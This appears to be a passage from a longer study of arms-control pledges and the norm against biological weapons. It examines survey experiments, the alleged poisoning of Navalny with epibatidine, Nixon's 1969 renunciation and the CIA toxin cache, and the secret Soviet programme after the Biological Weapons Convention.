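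The stigma did not stop governments from preparing to use biological weapons. During the Second World War, Britain tested anthrax bombs on a Scottish island and made five million cattle cakes laced with anthrax, to drop on German pastures if Germany used biological weapons first. Churchill also approved an order for 500,000 anthrax bombs from the United States, but the war ended before any arrived. British leaders accepted a norm against using biological weapons first but had no taboo on owning them.

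The United States acknowledged an offensive programme until 1969, but no government today claims a right to biological weapons. States that have broken the Biological Weapons Convention, including the Soviet Union, have hidden their programmes. Cross and Klotz, in *Perspectives on the Biological Weapons Convention*, argue that the treaty has strengthened a nearly universal norm even though it has no means of enforcement. Glenn Cross worked on the subject for American intelligence agencies, and Lynn Klotz has long campaigned for control of these weapons.

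A government that hides or denies a germ weapons programme may do so only because it expects condemnation. Whatever its motive, secrecy makes the weapon less useful as a deterrent, because a weapon deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. This is why nuclear powers advertise their missiles. A government that must deny having a germ weapon can't openly threaten anyone with it. The norm therefore makes the weapon less valuable even to a government that feels no shame, and it does this without inspectors. It works much less well against a government that wants the weapon for a surprise attack or a murder, where secrecy is an advantage.

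Cross and Klotz also think the norm has succeeded partly because most governments consider biological weapons useless in battle, which would make the treaty's wide support an example of the selection effect. They cite the researcher Seth Carus, who found that only Israel, Rhodesia and South Africa had probably used biological weapons since 1945, all in assassinations and other small operations. But this record does not prove that the weapons are useless, because a strong norm or fear of retaliation would also have kept them off the battlefield. Governments would also hardly have spent so much on weapons that everyone knew to be worthless. The three cases are evidence against a strong taboo, because they suggest that some governments used germs or toxins when they expected to get away with it.

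### What surveys show

Survey experiments can separate dislike of a weapon from dislike of its effects, at least among ordinary people. In January 2023, Allison and colleagues asked 1,046 American adults about a hypothetical war between Japan and both China and Russia, in which the United States was considering a strike on a Chinese or Russian arms factory. Each person rated twenty strikes, shown in pairs, from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval). The researchers randomly varied the weapon, the target country, the chance of success and the number of deaths, so they could estimate how much the weapon affected approval when the death toll and the chance of success were the same.

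| Change to the strike | Effect on approval, in points |
|---|---|
| Cyber instead of conventional weapons | +0.06 |
| Cluster instead of conventional weapons | −0.24 |
| Chemical instead of conventional weapons | −0.73 |
| Biological instead of conventional weapons | −0.76 |
| Nuclear instead of conventional weapons | −0.91 |
| 95% instead of 65% chance of success | +0.18 |
| "A massive amount" of deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |

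The people who gave these ratings cared about more than results. Switching from conventional to biological weapons lowered approval more than going from "some" deaths to "a massive amount", although the paper calls casualties the main influence on support. A better chance of success raised approval of a conventional strike by about 0.27 points but of a biological one by only 0.09.

Fear of retaliation does not seem to explain the answers either. Respondents thought a significant counterattack about equally likely after a conventional strike (87.1 per cent) and a chemical one (87.6 per cent), but they much preferred the conventional strike. However, the experiment did not measure how severe they expected the counterattack to be, and governments in the Second World War worried about gas falling on their own cities. The experiment therefore gives only limited support to the view that the aversion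 is moral.

People may also give the answer they think is respectable. Blair, Chu and Schwartz (2022), in *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons*, tested for this with list experiments, in which respondents report how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. A random half of respondents get a list with one extra, sensitive statement. If the average is 2.0 without that statement and 2.25 with it, about a quarter of people agree with it. In three experiments, between 10 and 17 per cent of Americans misstated their views on using chemical weapons when asked directly. A summary of the study from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2022) puts open support at about 10 per cent and hidden support at about 15 per cent, so roughly a quarter of the public would accept chemical weapons in war.

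The remaining three-quarters or so apparently mean their opposition. The hidden supporters resemble a government that conceals a programme, because they know the norm and obey it only when others can see. The study was about chemical weapons, so the share may be different for biological weapons.

Soldiers' attitudes may matter more than the public's. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2024) uses evidence from the Pacific theatre, where training had exposed some troops to tear gas. Those troops were less willing to support the use of chemical weapons, so armies' dislike of gas may come partly from having breathed it. None of these surveys covers the few officials who would decide on a secret programme, and those officials would not seek public approval.

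### The death of Alexei Navalny

Cross and Klotz thought that assassinations and the suppression of domestic opponents were the greatest threat to the norm against biological weapons. Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden made such an accusation against Russia in February 2026. They announced that their laboratories had found epibatidine in samples from the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who had died in an Arctic prison two years earlier. Epibatidine is a toxin found in South American frogs and does not occur naturally in Russia. The Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) describes the laboratory finding as conclusive but calls poisoning only "highly likely" to have caused the death. The five governments also infer that the Russian state was responsible, because it held Navalny in custody and had the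 means and a motive. The statement does not explain how they obtained the samples.

Russia denies the accusation, calling it "a Western propaganda hoax", according to Reuters' *European allies say Navalny was poisoned by dart frog toxin* (2026). In July, Britain imposed sanctions on two Russian researchers over the toxin, as The Jerusalem Post's *UK sanctions Russians involved with chemical weapons that killed Navalny* reports. In October, it warned the governing council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban, that the norm would erode if violations went unchallenged. The warning, in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, also covered Russia's alleged use of nerve agents and of toxic chemicals in Ukraine.

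In November Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's governing council. Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia received 46 votes, Poland 117 and Estonia 111, according to UA.News' *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body*. This looks like damage to Russia's reputation, but the toxin accusation can't be the main reason, since the first three defeats came before it.

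If the accusation is true, Russia used a weapon it could deny having, and it continues to deny it. That would be a serious breach, but Russia has not claimed a right to use toxins, and one murder in a prison is weak evidence of whether an army would spread disease in a war. The Geneva Protocol applies only to war, but the Biological Weapons Convention covers the case because anyone who kills with a toxin must first make or acquire it for a purpose the convention forbids.

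Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, has used the overlap between the biological and chemical weapons treaties to defend his country. He argues that toxins such as epibatidine fall under the Biological Weapons Convention and not the chemical treaty, so the OPCW should not discuss them, according to Gazeta.ru's *Россия отвергла обвинения в отравлении Навального* (2026). The argument is weak, because the chemical treaty bans any toxic chemical used as a weapon, including toxins from living things. But Russia would benefit if other governments accepted it, because the OPCW has inspectors and laboratories, whereas a complaint under the Biological Weapons Convention would go to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

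## The American renunciation of 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and he asked for nothing in return. The Biological Weapons Convention did not exist yet, the United States had not ratified the Geneva Protocol, and no foreign inspector would check that the weapons were gone. The American programme dated from the Second World War and was still in working order, with laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland, a production plant at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, and stocks of germs and toxins. Many of Nixon's officials, however, doubted that the arsenal was worth much.

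### The review and its reasons

According to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird asked for a review on 30 April 1969, expecting growing criticism of the chemical and biological programmes. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered the review on 28 May. His National Security Council staff then admitted that the United States had "no comprehensive or coherent national policy" on these weapons.

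Few of the civilians involved wanted to keep biological weapons. A panel of the president's scientific advisers recommended that summer that the United States stop all offensive work and destroy its stocks, and in October Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, pressed Kissinger to act on the recommendation. Laird wanted to keep only defensive research and enough testing to guard against technological surprise. Germs take days to make people ill, and wind and sunlight make their effects hard to predict. The United States could also answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons.

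Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, made a second argument. According to Cross and Klotz, he visited Fort Detrick in the early 1960s and asked why the United States was making anthrax. His guide replied that it was much cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was a reason to stop, because a rich country benefits when mass killing is expensive. He later sent papers to Kissinger, a former Harvard colleague.

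A germ weapon that added little to the American nuclear arsenal could have been valuable to a poor state without one, so it was consistent to call the weapon useless to the United States and still worry that others would get it. Meselson's argument also helps explain why Nixon made a public announcement and supported a British proposal for a treaty. If he had only thought the weapons useless, he could have closed the programme quietly.

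Nixon also wanted the credit, at a time when the Vietnam War had increased criticism of the programme. He had Kissinger tell the White House staff that his predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, could not have achieved the renunciation. How much each motive mattered is hard to judge, and Wampler notes that neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs.

### From the directive to the destruction of stocks

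Kissinger sent the orders on the day of the announcement, in the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969). The United States would renounce every method of biological warfare, including germs that only incapacitate people. Laird was to recommend how to dispose of the stocks, and a committee of under secretaries was to review the remaining research every year. That research had to be defensive, but scientists could study the "offensive aspects" of germs when they needed to know what to defend against.

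Officials had already noticed that this exception would be hard to apply. According to minutes held by the Nixon Library (2019), the group overseeing the review asked in the autumn for a clearer distinction between offensive and defensive research. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memo* (1969), a draft from 17 November, would have had an interagency group check whether the Pentagon's proposed research was defensive. The final directive includes the annual review but not this check.

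The directive also left the status of toxins unsettled. Toxins are poisons made by living things, but unlike germs, they can't reproduce. In December 1969 the American stock included 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin, which is lethal, a few hundred pounds of staphylococcal enterotoxin, which makes people violently ill, and very small research quantities of shellfish poison and snake venom. Michael Guhin, an aide to Kissinger, recommended treating toxins as chemicals, which would have allowed the military to keep any it found useful.

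By February 1970 officials disagreed about what toxin work to allow. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to keep the option of making toxins by any method and storing them. DuBridge, in *Memorandum From the President's Science Adviser*, favoured giving up production from living organisms but letting the Pentagon develop toxins that it could synthesise like ordinary chemicals. Nixon was stricter than both, and on 14 February he renounced toxin weapons however they were made. A second directive followed on 20 February.

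Laird sent Nixon his plans on 6 July 1970. The stocks to be destroyed included 220 pounds (100 kg) of anthrax. Laird proposed to cut the biological research budget from about $20 million a year to $10 million, and to transfer the main laboratories at Fort Detrick and the Pine Bluff plant to the Department of Health, Education and Welfare. According to a 1970 memorandum published by the State Department, the agencies agreed on every stage of the Army's destruction plan except the last, the disposal of material that was already inactive.

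Workers at Pine Bluff destroyed the main stocks between May 1971 and May 1972, and the plant became a civilian toxicology laboratory. According to a letter in the Meselson Archive, scientific advisers had looked for civilian uses for the old weapons laboratories. In October 1971 Nixon announced that Fort Detrick would become a centre for cancer research. The Army stayed there and continued its defensive work, so the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy* (2012) is wrong to describe the 1969 decision as an end to all research.

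These orders, budget cuts and new uses for the buildings are what the guidance channel predicts. Most of them came before the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972, so they did not depend on a treaty.

### Whether the pledge caused the restraint

The selection effect explains much of the November decision. Before Nixon promised to give up germ weapons, his officials had concluded that they were of little use. In the same directive he kept lethal chemical weapons for deterrence and retaliation. He also exempted tear gas and herbicides, which American forces were using in Vietnam, from his promise not to use chemical weapons first. If moral revulsion or respect for the Geneva Protocol had been the main motive, he would probably have treated germ and chemical weapons more alike.

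The toxin decision is better evidence that a pledge can restrain a government. The Joint Chiefs still considered at least one of these weapons, the enterotoxin, worth developing. Without the November announcement, a few hundred pounds of it would hardly have needed the president's attention. But to make more, the Pentagon would have had to grow bacteria at Pine Bluff, which would have looked a lot like the programme Nixon had just renounced. DuBridge argued that giving up such production would answer most of the critics. The sacrifice was still modest, because the United States did not yet know how to make toxins by chemical synthesis.

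The pledge probably also led the government to get rid of its biological weapons more thoroughly. Armed forces often leave weapons in storage after losing interest in them. The United States kept ageing chemical munitions for decades, at first partly as a deterrent, and finished destroying them only in 2023. DuBridge urged the White House to publicise the destruction of the germ stocks so that other countries would believe the promise. By 1972 a president who changed his mind would have had to ask Congress for money for new stocks and a new production plant.

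### The toxin in the CIA vault

The orders did not work as well at the Central Intelligence Agency. Since 1952 the Army's laboratories at Fort Detrick had developed and stored poisons and germs for the CIA, in a secret project later known as MKNAOMI. In 1975 CIA staff investigating the project found no record that anyone had destroyed them. They searched the agency's storage and, according to the CIA, found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin, enough to kill thousands of people, and 8 milligrams of cobra venom in a little-used vault.

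Wampler writes that the CIA also kept 100 grams of anthrax, as well as smallpox and other germs. Wampler is probably confusing these with the stock that Fort Detrick held for the agency before Nixon's order. The CIA mentions only the toxin and the venom in its account of the search.

That September, a Senate committee led by Frank Church questioned the officials who should have carried out the order. The table shows what happened to the order at each level of the chain of command, according to their testimony.

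| Official | Position in early 1970 | Instruction received | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Helms | Director of the CIA | Both presidential directives, in writing | Agreed with his deputy, orally, to end the programme |
| Thomas Karamessines | Head of covert operations | Oral agreement with Helms | Told Gottlieb to end it and return any material to Fort Detrick for destruction |
| Sidney Gottlieb | Head of technical services | Oral order | Approved the closure of MKNAOMI and reported that the order had been carried out |
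| Nathan Gordon | Head of the chemistry branch | None to destroy anything, by his account | Closed MKNAOMI, then accepted the toxin |

Gordon had first drafted a memorandum that offered a way to keep the stock by moving it to a private laboratory. In the Church Committee's *Testimony of Nathan Gordon*, he recalled that Gottlieb rejected this and decided to leave the project. Gordon then went to Fort Detrick and told the Army to do as it saw fit with everything it held for the CIA, so up to this point he was doing roughly what Helms wanted.

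Some days later Charles Senseney, the Army's project officer, telephoned to ask whether the CIA would like to keep its 5 grams of shellfish toxin. Gordon discussed the offer with two colleagues and accepted. They put the toxin in a freezer and did not tell their superiors. The containers also held more than 5 additional grams that had apparently belonged to the Army, although Gordon said he did not learn this until 1975.

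Gordon told the senators that he had considered the toxin a chemical, and so outside the president's order. This would have been defensible in December 1969, when Guhin and DuBridge also thought toxins should count as chemicals. But the February directive covered toxins whether they came from living things or chemical synthesis. Gordon also admitted knowing that the Army was about to destroy the same toxin.

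In the Church Committee's *Testimony of Ambassador Richard Helms* (1975), Helms made no such excuse and agreed that the order applied to the CIA and that keeping the toxin breached his instructions. He had put nothing in writing, and said he trusted Karamessines and Gottlieb so completely that their agreement was "as good as writing it in letters of blood". He also said the White House had strictly limited who could see secret papers such as the toxin directive. When Church asked who had told him that the toxins were gone, Helms replied that he had read it in the newspapers, among other things.

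Because there was no written order, no one could establish where the instruction had been lost. Karamessines remembered telling Gottlieb to return whatever the agency held, but Gordon remembered only a decision to end a project. Each account protected the man who gave it. Gordon said he would have been "a darned fool" not to search his laboratory if he had received an order to destroy its biological agents. This was convenient to say in 1975, but a written order with a list to sign would have forced him to hand over the toxin or knowingly lie.

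Nobody outside the CIA was in a good position to notice. Helms did not tell the officials conducting the 1969 review that the agency had biological weapons, and he did not remember telling Kissinger or Nixon. A Defense Department witness told the Church Committee that the Pentagon's inventories did not show the 11 grams. In *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Program*, Irwin (1971) promised that the under secretaries would keep monitoring the whole programme, but they could hardly monitor a stock that was missing from the inventories.

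The toxin is weak evidence that the renunciation was a fraud, although Soviet officials suspected one. Gordon testified that he did no research with it, and that there was far more of it than any operation in his time required. The toxin came to light before the deadline for destroying stocks under the Biological Weapons Convention, which had taken effect in March 1975 and gave members nine months. But a few middle-ranking employees had kept a banned poison for five years, against the wishes of the president and their own director, and the government had no routine check that would have found it.

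### The biodefence projects revealed in 2001

Later disputes were about what the government had knowingly approved. On 4 September 2001 Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* on three secret projects:

- **Clear Vision:** The CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs, because it feared that such devices were for sale abroad.
- **Bacchus:** Pentagon specialists assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial equipment, to find out how easily a terrorist group or a hostile state could do the same.
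- **Jefferson:** The Pentagon planned to reproduce a genetically altered form of anthrax that Russian scientists had created, to test whether the American vaccine worked against it.

The first two projects used harmless substitutes for real germs. The Bush administration defended all three as consistent with the convention because their purpose was defensive. Its argument resembled Nixon's exception for studying offensive aspects. Critics replied that any government could describe weapons work as defensive. Wampler notes that some American officials had also worried that the projects might violate the convention.

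The defence is strongest for Jefferson, since Article I permits work on vaccines. But it depends on how much of the strain the scientists make and what they do with the results, and other governments could check neither. Bacchus produced no dangerous germs, so it is hard to call it a breach. But an outsider who discovered the factory would have seen secretly purchased equipment in a remote place, a standard warning sign of a weapons programme.

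Clear Vision's legality is the most doubtful of the three. Article I's clause on delivery equipment covers anything "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes" and has no exception for protective work. Officials answered that the bomblet lacked a fuse and other parts and was meant to help the United States defend itself. The critics' reading fits the text better, because if the builder's motive could make a bomblet legal, a government could exempt almost any delivery equipment by calling it defensive.

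The episode gives some support to the theory of legal commitment. Officials argued about what the treaty permitted, and there is no sign that they were considering a return to germ weapons. But the government was judging its own conduct in secret, and weeks earlier it had rejected the inspection protocol, partly to protect its biodefence work. Pentagon reviewers now check whether such projects comply with the treaty, but they work for the same government. If an American analyst had found the same kind of bomblet in a Russian laboratory, the analyst would probably have reported it as evidence of a weapons programme.

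## The Soviet Union signs the convention and expands its programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, soon after its leaders approved a large secret expansion of their germ weapons programme. The programme became the biggest in history and lasted until at least 1992. Whereas the American lapses after 1969 involved a few grams of toxin in a vault and some disputed defensive projects, the Soviet government deliberately broke the central promise of the treaty from the day it took effect. Any constraint from unverified pledges should therefore be hardest to find in the Soviet case.

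### From the British draft to ratification

Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone in July 1969. Until then governments had discussed chemical and biological weapons together, and the Soviet Union at first insisted on keeping them together. In March 1971 it offered a draft that covered only biological weapons. American and Soviet negotiators then settled the final text between them. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg's 2014 testimony to a congressional committee, they deleted the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification.

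The British draft had no permanent inspectors, so losing its verification provisions mattered less than it might seem. The draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate complaints of germ weapons use, but it left other complaints to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. A ban on research would have been almost impossible to police, though it would have deprived a cheating government of one excuse. The deletions reflected American as well as Soviet positions. Moscow had refused foreign inspectors for decades, and Washington had just given up its own germ weapons without asking for inspections and wanted to keep its defensive laboratories.

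The UN General Assembly endorsed the finished text in December 1971. According to Leitenberg, the Central Committee of the Communist Party, under Leonid Brezhnev, approved expanding the weapons programme at the end of that year. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) places the decision more broadly between 1969 and 1971. If Leitenberg is right, the leaders knew the treaty's wording when they decided to violate it. An earlier decision would mean that they negotiated a treaty they already intended to break. In either case, they decided to violate the treaty before they signed it.

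The Soviet Union signed the convention a month before Brezhnev and Nixon concluded SALT I, the first agreement to limit their countries' long-range nuclear weapons. Along with Britain and the United States, it also became one of the convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official records. It ratified the convention in February 1975 and declared that it had no biological weapons and so had nothing to report. The Soviet Union kept its stocks after the convention took effect on 26 March.

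### Where the evidence comes from

Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from people who did not take part in them. The standard account is a 2012 history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. According to the Federation of American Scientists' review of the book, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, they interviewed about a dozen former Soviet weapons scientists and dozens of other people. Leitenberg's testimony and Zilinskas's paper draw on the same research, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

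The scientists could describe the laboratories where they had worked. But Zilinskas writes that even the managers among them were not cleared to know what the party leadership and the General Staff had discussed, so their accounts of motives are second-hand. The same limit applies to the defectors who revealed the programme in 1989 and 1992. One of them, Ken Alibek, also described work on long-range missiles loaded with germs, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas concluded that nobody ever completed or tested such a weapon.

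The best documents come from Vitaly Kataev, who advised the Central Committee's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The Kataev Archive* (2009), his collection, now at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, contains his notes from the time and copies of official papers. The papers on biological weapons that Leitenberg used date from 1986 to 1992. They prove that Mikhail Gorbachev and several of his colleagues knew about the programme. They cannot show what Brezhnev's Politburo was thinking in 1971, and the relevant Russian archives are closed.

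There is little serious doubt that the Soviet Union violated the convention. A Russian deputy foreign minister acknowledged it in September 1992, as the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported, although Russia has since gone back to denying it. It is uncertain why Soviet leaders did it and how they expected to use the weapons.

### Biopreparat and its cover stories

The Soviet army had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s. To run the expanded programme, the General Staff replaced the directorate that had managed the old one with a new 15th Directorate. It controlled military institutes in Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk, and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. These institutes largely continued with traditional methods of breeding and selecting germs. Most of the new genetic research went to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation within the state agency for the microbiological industry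 that in practice reported to the 15th Directorate. The Military-Industrial Commission, which supervised all kinds of Soviet weapons projects, oversaw the work and helped keep it going. The Ministry of Agriculture ran a separate programme against crops and livestock, and institutes of the Academy of Sciences and the Ministry of Health contributed research.

Zilinskas says a top-secret edict of 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, while Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, dates the building of its network from the mid-1970s. Both can be right, since an organisation of this size takes years to set up. In 1974 the government issued a public edict promoting biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, which gave the new laboratories a respectable reason to exist. The Soviet Union already had a large industry that grew microbes for medicines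 and animal feed, so new fermenters and newly hired biologists did not look strange.

Most institutes had two cover stories, which officials called "legends". CISSM (2013), Leitenberg's research centre at the University of Maryland, describes the system in a set of slides about the book. The open legend, for neighbours and visitors, was that the institute did civilian work, which was true of about 15 per cent of its work. The closed legend, for much of the staff, was that the institute was developing defences against enemy germ weapons. Only people with a special "F clearance" were officially told that the purpose was offensive. At Vector, the institute in Siberia that studied viruses, 30 people out of 4,200 had this clearance. Institutes used post office box numbers instead of addresses, and each had two KGB departments to guard its documents and communications.

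More than 30 people at Vector must have guessed what the work was. Igor Domaradskij, who led Biopreparat's research council, remarked that only someone with milk still wet on his lips could have failed to understand it. A scientist who guesses is less able to object than one who has been told, because he must first admit to knowing a secret.

The number of sites depends on what one counts. Leitenberg gives 40 to 50 facilities, plus the island. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 others under civilian cover. The CISSM slides attribute about 45 to Biopreparat alone and about eight to the Ministry of Agriculture. Some of the difference must come from institutes that did only occasional weapons work. Factories kept mostly in reserve for war also complicate the count. Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight of these "mobilisation"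 plants, which together could have begun making thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order.

Estimates of the staff are rougher. Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people, roughly half of them in Biopreparat. That total includes guards, technicians and people making ordinary vaccines. The government told far fewer people about the weapons, and nobody has published a reliable count of them.

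### Why the leaders wanted it

Domaradskij recalled that in the late 1960s the Soviet programme produced so little that the military command considered closing it. Many senior officers, much like Nixon's advisers, thought that nuclear weapons had made biological weapons unnecessary. Soviet biology was also backward, because Stalin and Khrushchev had supported the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected modern genetics and had it banned from teaching and research. His influence faded only after Khrushchev fell in 1964.

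Yuri Ovchinnikov, a gifted chemist with good party connections, saw weapons work as a way to rescue the science. In 1970 or 1971 he and other members of the Academy of Sciences wrote to the Central Committee about using the new molecular biology for weapons. Several of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's informants thought he had little personal interest in weapons and wanted money and influence for his field. He supposedly said that the party would not pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though Zilinskas admits the quotation may be apocryphal. Most of the former weapons scientists said Ovchinnikov did the most to win the government over.

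He needed a military ally and found one in General Yefim Smirnov, the army doctor who had directed the military programme since the 1950s. Some officers wanted to end the programme, and genetic engineering gave Smirnov a new argument for keeping it. Brezhnev disliked military questions and left them to the Ministry of Defence, so a few determined people could get the decision they wanted. Even then, the ministry seems to have been lukewarm, and its own institutes kept using some of the old methods.

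This account may exaggerate how far the scientists' lobbying drove the expansion. The informants came mainly from the civilian side of the programme, so they saw the lobbying there at first hand but much less of what the generals wanted. Zilinskas suggests that the General Staff thought it was behind the United States in nuclear weapons and hoped for a surprise that would improve its position after a nuclear war. A significant number of the scientists believed that the target was China, though none of them had seen a war plan.

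The leaders also had little reason to expect that anyone would catch them. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, wrote in his memoir *Breaking with Moscow* (1985) that the military opposed any treaty of this kind but told the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, to sign anyway, because without international controls nobody would know. This is one defector's recollection, but it fits what followed. Leitenberg and Zilinskas judge that American intelligence on the programme was meagre and often dubious throughout the 1970s.

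### Did Moscow think Washington was cheating?

All the former scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had attended briefings where KGB officers told them the United States was still developing germ weapons. When the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, visited the former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, he complained that the tour was superficial. Conversion to cancer research had barely begun, and the buildings looked much as the Army had left them.

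Some Soviet officials may have sincerely believed in an American threat. In 1970 an American army journal published an article on "ethnic weapons", which imagined germs or chemicals that would harm only certain populations. A Soviet military journal was unlikely to print such an article without official approval, and Zilinskas thinks Soviet officers assumed the same was true of American journals. The Soviet army's intelligence service also often exaggerated American strength, which helped generals get money.

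But the briefings are poor evidence of what the leaders believed. A government that wants its scientists to build a forbidden weapon will tell them that the enemy has it. Scientists who attended said that the KGB never offered any proof. CISSM's slides list another motive, the chance to gain an advantage now that the American programme had ended. That motive makes sense only if at least some of the decision-makers believed Nixon. Zilinskas is confident that the heads of the intelligence services knew the truth and did not pass it down. He has no document to show this, but it would explain how both motives could exist in the same government.

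The United States may have encouraged the suspicion. From the mid-1960s the FBI and the Army used double agents to feed false information to Soviet intelligence. They included Joseph Cassidy, an American sergeant who passed on misleading documents about chemical weapons, and Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who worked for the Americans. After Nixon's announcement in November 1969, the false information also included a claim that the United States had kept a secret germ weapons programme. The White House and the CIA did not find out about this until 1971, and the deception stopped by the middle of that year.

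The historian and former CIA analyst Raymond Garthoff brought the episode to wider attention. In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), he asked whether American intelligence had been too clever. Lobster's *Cold War Stories* reports that he told a conference the Cassidy operation may have spurred Soviet work on deadlier chemical and biological agents. The timing gives this idea some support, since the false message about germs reached Moscow in the same months that Ovchinnikov and Smirnov were making their case.

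Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in 2012 that the deception may have reinforced a belief that the Soviet Union already held. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He pointed out that the Central Committee documents never mention the deception, and that Soviet intelligence never identified where in the United States the secret programme was. He had also interviewed former officials and senior scientists, and according to CISSM's slides, no informant had heard of the operation.

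That is too confident, because the documents date from fifteen years or more after the decision, and what they omit is weak evidence about 1971. Informants who were not cleared to know the Politburo's reasons would not have known its intelligence sources either. A better argument against the deception theory is that Soviet suspicion began before the false message. Garthoff found an index entry for a secret decree of August 1967, which apparently called for Soviet preparations to match a supposedly successful American programme. The United States did have a programme at that time. The scientists and Smirnov also had their own reasons to lobby, whatever the spies reported. At most, the operation may have given them useful evidence. It was still reckless, because an unverified pledge depends on the other side believing it, and American agencies were secretly telling the Soviet Union not to believe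 the American pledge.

### The four channels

There is no sign that legal commitment changed the argument inside the Soviet government once the treaty took effect. The Soviet Union did not destroy its stocks by the deadline, and more than a decade passed before the Politburo is known to have discussed doing so. It was also slow to pass the kind of national law that Article IV calls for. In August 1990 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, was still telling the Americans that his government was "considering" a law to punish violations, according to his talking points, published in translation as *Biological weapons*. A lawyer may have objected in 1975, and the record could be in the closed archives, but any such objection failed.

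Zilinskas writes that the Soviet germ programme had a higher secrecy classification than nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal. The officials in charge therefore understood that the treaty would outlaw the programme, and treated this as a reason to hide it.

Guidance failed even more clearly, because the weapons establishment received a new directorate, a new civilian network and more money instead of orders to close production lines. Abram Chayes had argued that a large violation would have to get past many officials with reasons to block it. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, but its legends, or cover stories, let the government tell very few of them what they would need to know to object. *Pravda* reported that the convention had taken effect but did not print Article I or Article II. Former Biopreparat scientists say that nobody told them about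 the treaty.

The diplomats who might have defended the convention were equally weak. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested giving the Americans a little more information about a suspicious anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that this would contradict all the Soviet Union's claims to have no biological weapons. According to Hoffman, a deputy foreign minister withdrew the wording the next day, and two Central Committee officials complained that he had no right to disclose such information. The compartments that Chayes and Chayes had mentioned only in a footnote were decisive for this treaty.

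Of the ways a pledge might constrain a state, reputation is the one whose theory best fits the Soviet case, although it did not produce compliance. Soviet leaders plainly cared about their standing. Shevardnadze's talking points first acknowledge that his state's "credibility and prestige are at issue", then deny that it had any biological weapons. Guzman's theory allows for a state that values its reputation but still cheats, because the likely damage from cheating is small when exposure is improbable. In the 1970s, lying protected the Soviet reputation with less sacrifice than disarming would have required. Signing also brought an immediate benefit, since it showed goodwill when Brezhnev wanted arms agreements, credit and technology from the West.

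The remaining possible constraint is the norm against biological weapons. The people who ran the programme clearly had no strong taboo against them, because they built factories to make germs by the ton. Some of their habits might suggest unease. Politburo papers refer to the programme as "Special Problems". Managers at the military institutes told their scientists about the convention, but added that the Americans were breaking it and that the scientists' job was to defend the motherland. People seldom justify something they regard as normal. However, code names are routine in secret work, and the excuse about the Americans would have helped morale even if nobody felt guilty. At most, the norm made the programme's managers justify the work to their staff.

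### What secrecy did to the programme

The pledge may still have affected the kind of programme the Soviet Union ran. Zilinskas notes that by signing, Moscow gave up the chance to use its germ weapons openly as a deterrent. Concealment also cost money, because institutes needed some real civilian work, layers of clearance and their own KGB staff. It also prevented scientists from talking to colleagues whose work could have helped them.

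By 1990 the Soviet stockpile of biological weapons still consisted entirely of older types, although the programme had tested newer ones. Leitenberg found that the Soviet military could spread germs from medium bombers or with small bomblets dropped from aircraft, and that neither method could reach any part of the United States except Alaska. He and Zilinskas never learned what the armed forces planned to do with the weapons. In a separate project, researchers interviewed former Soviet planners about strategy between 1990 and 1993, and Zilinskas could not find the word "biological" anywhere in the two volumes that resulted. The planners may have been keeping quiet, but quite likely most of them did not know about the weapons and so could not plan to use them.

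Invented numbers can illustrate this loss in the earlier model. A government whose leader orders the violation gains 10 and gives up 4, for a net gain of 6. If secrecy halves the gain to 5, the net gain falls to 1. The government still cheats, but the pledge has removed most of its net gain.

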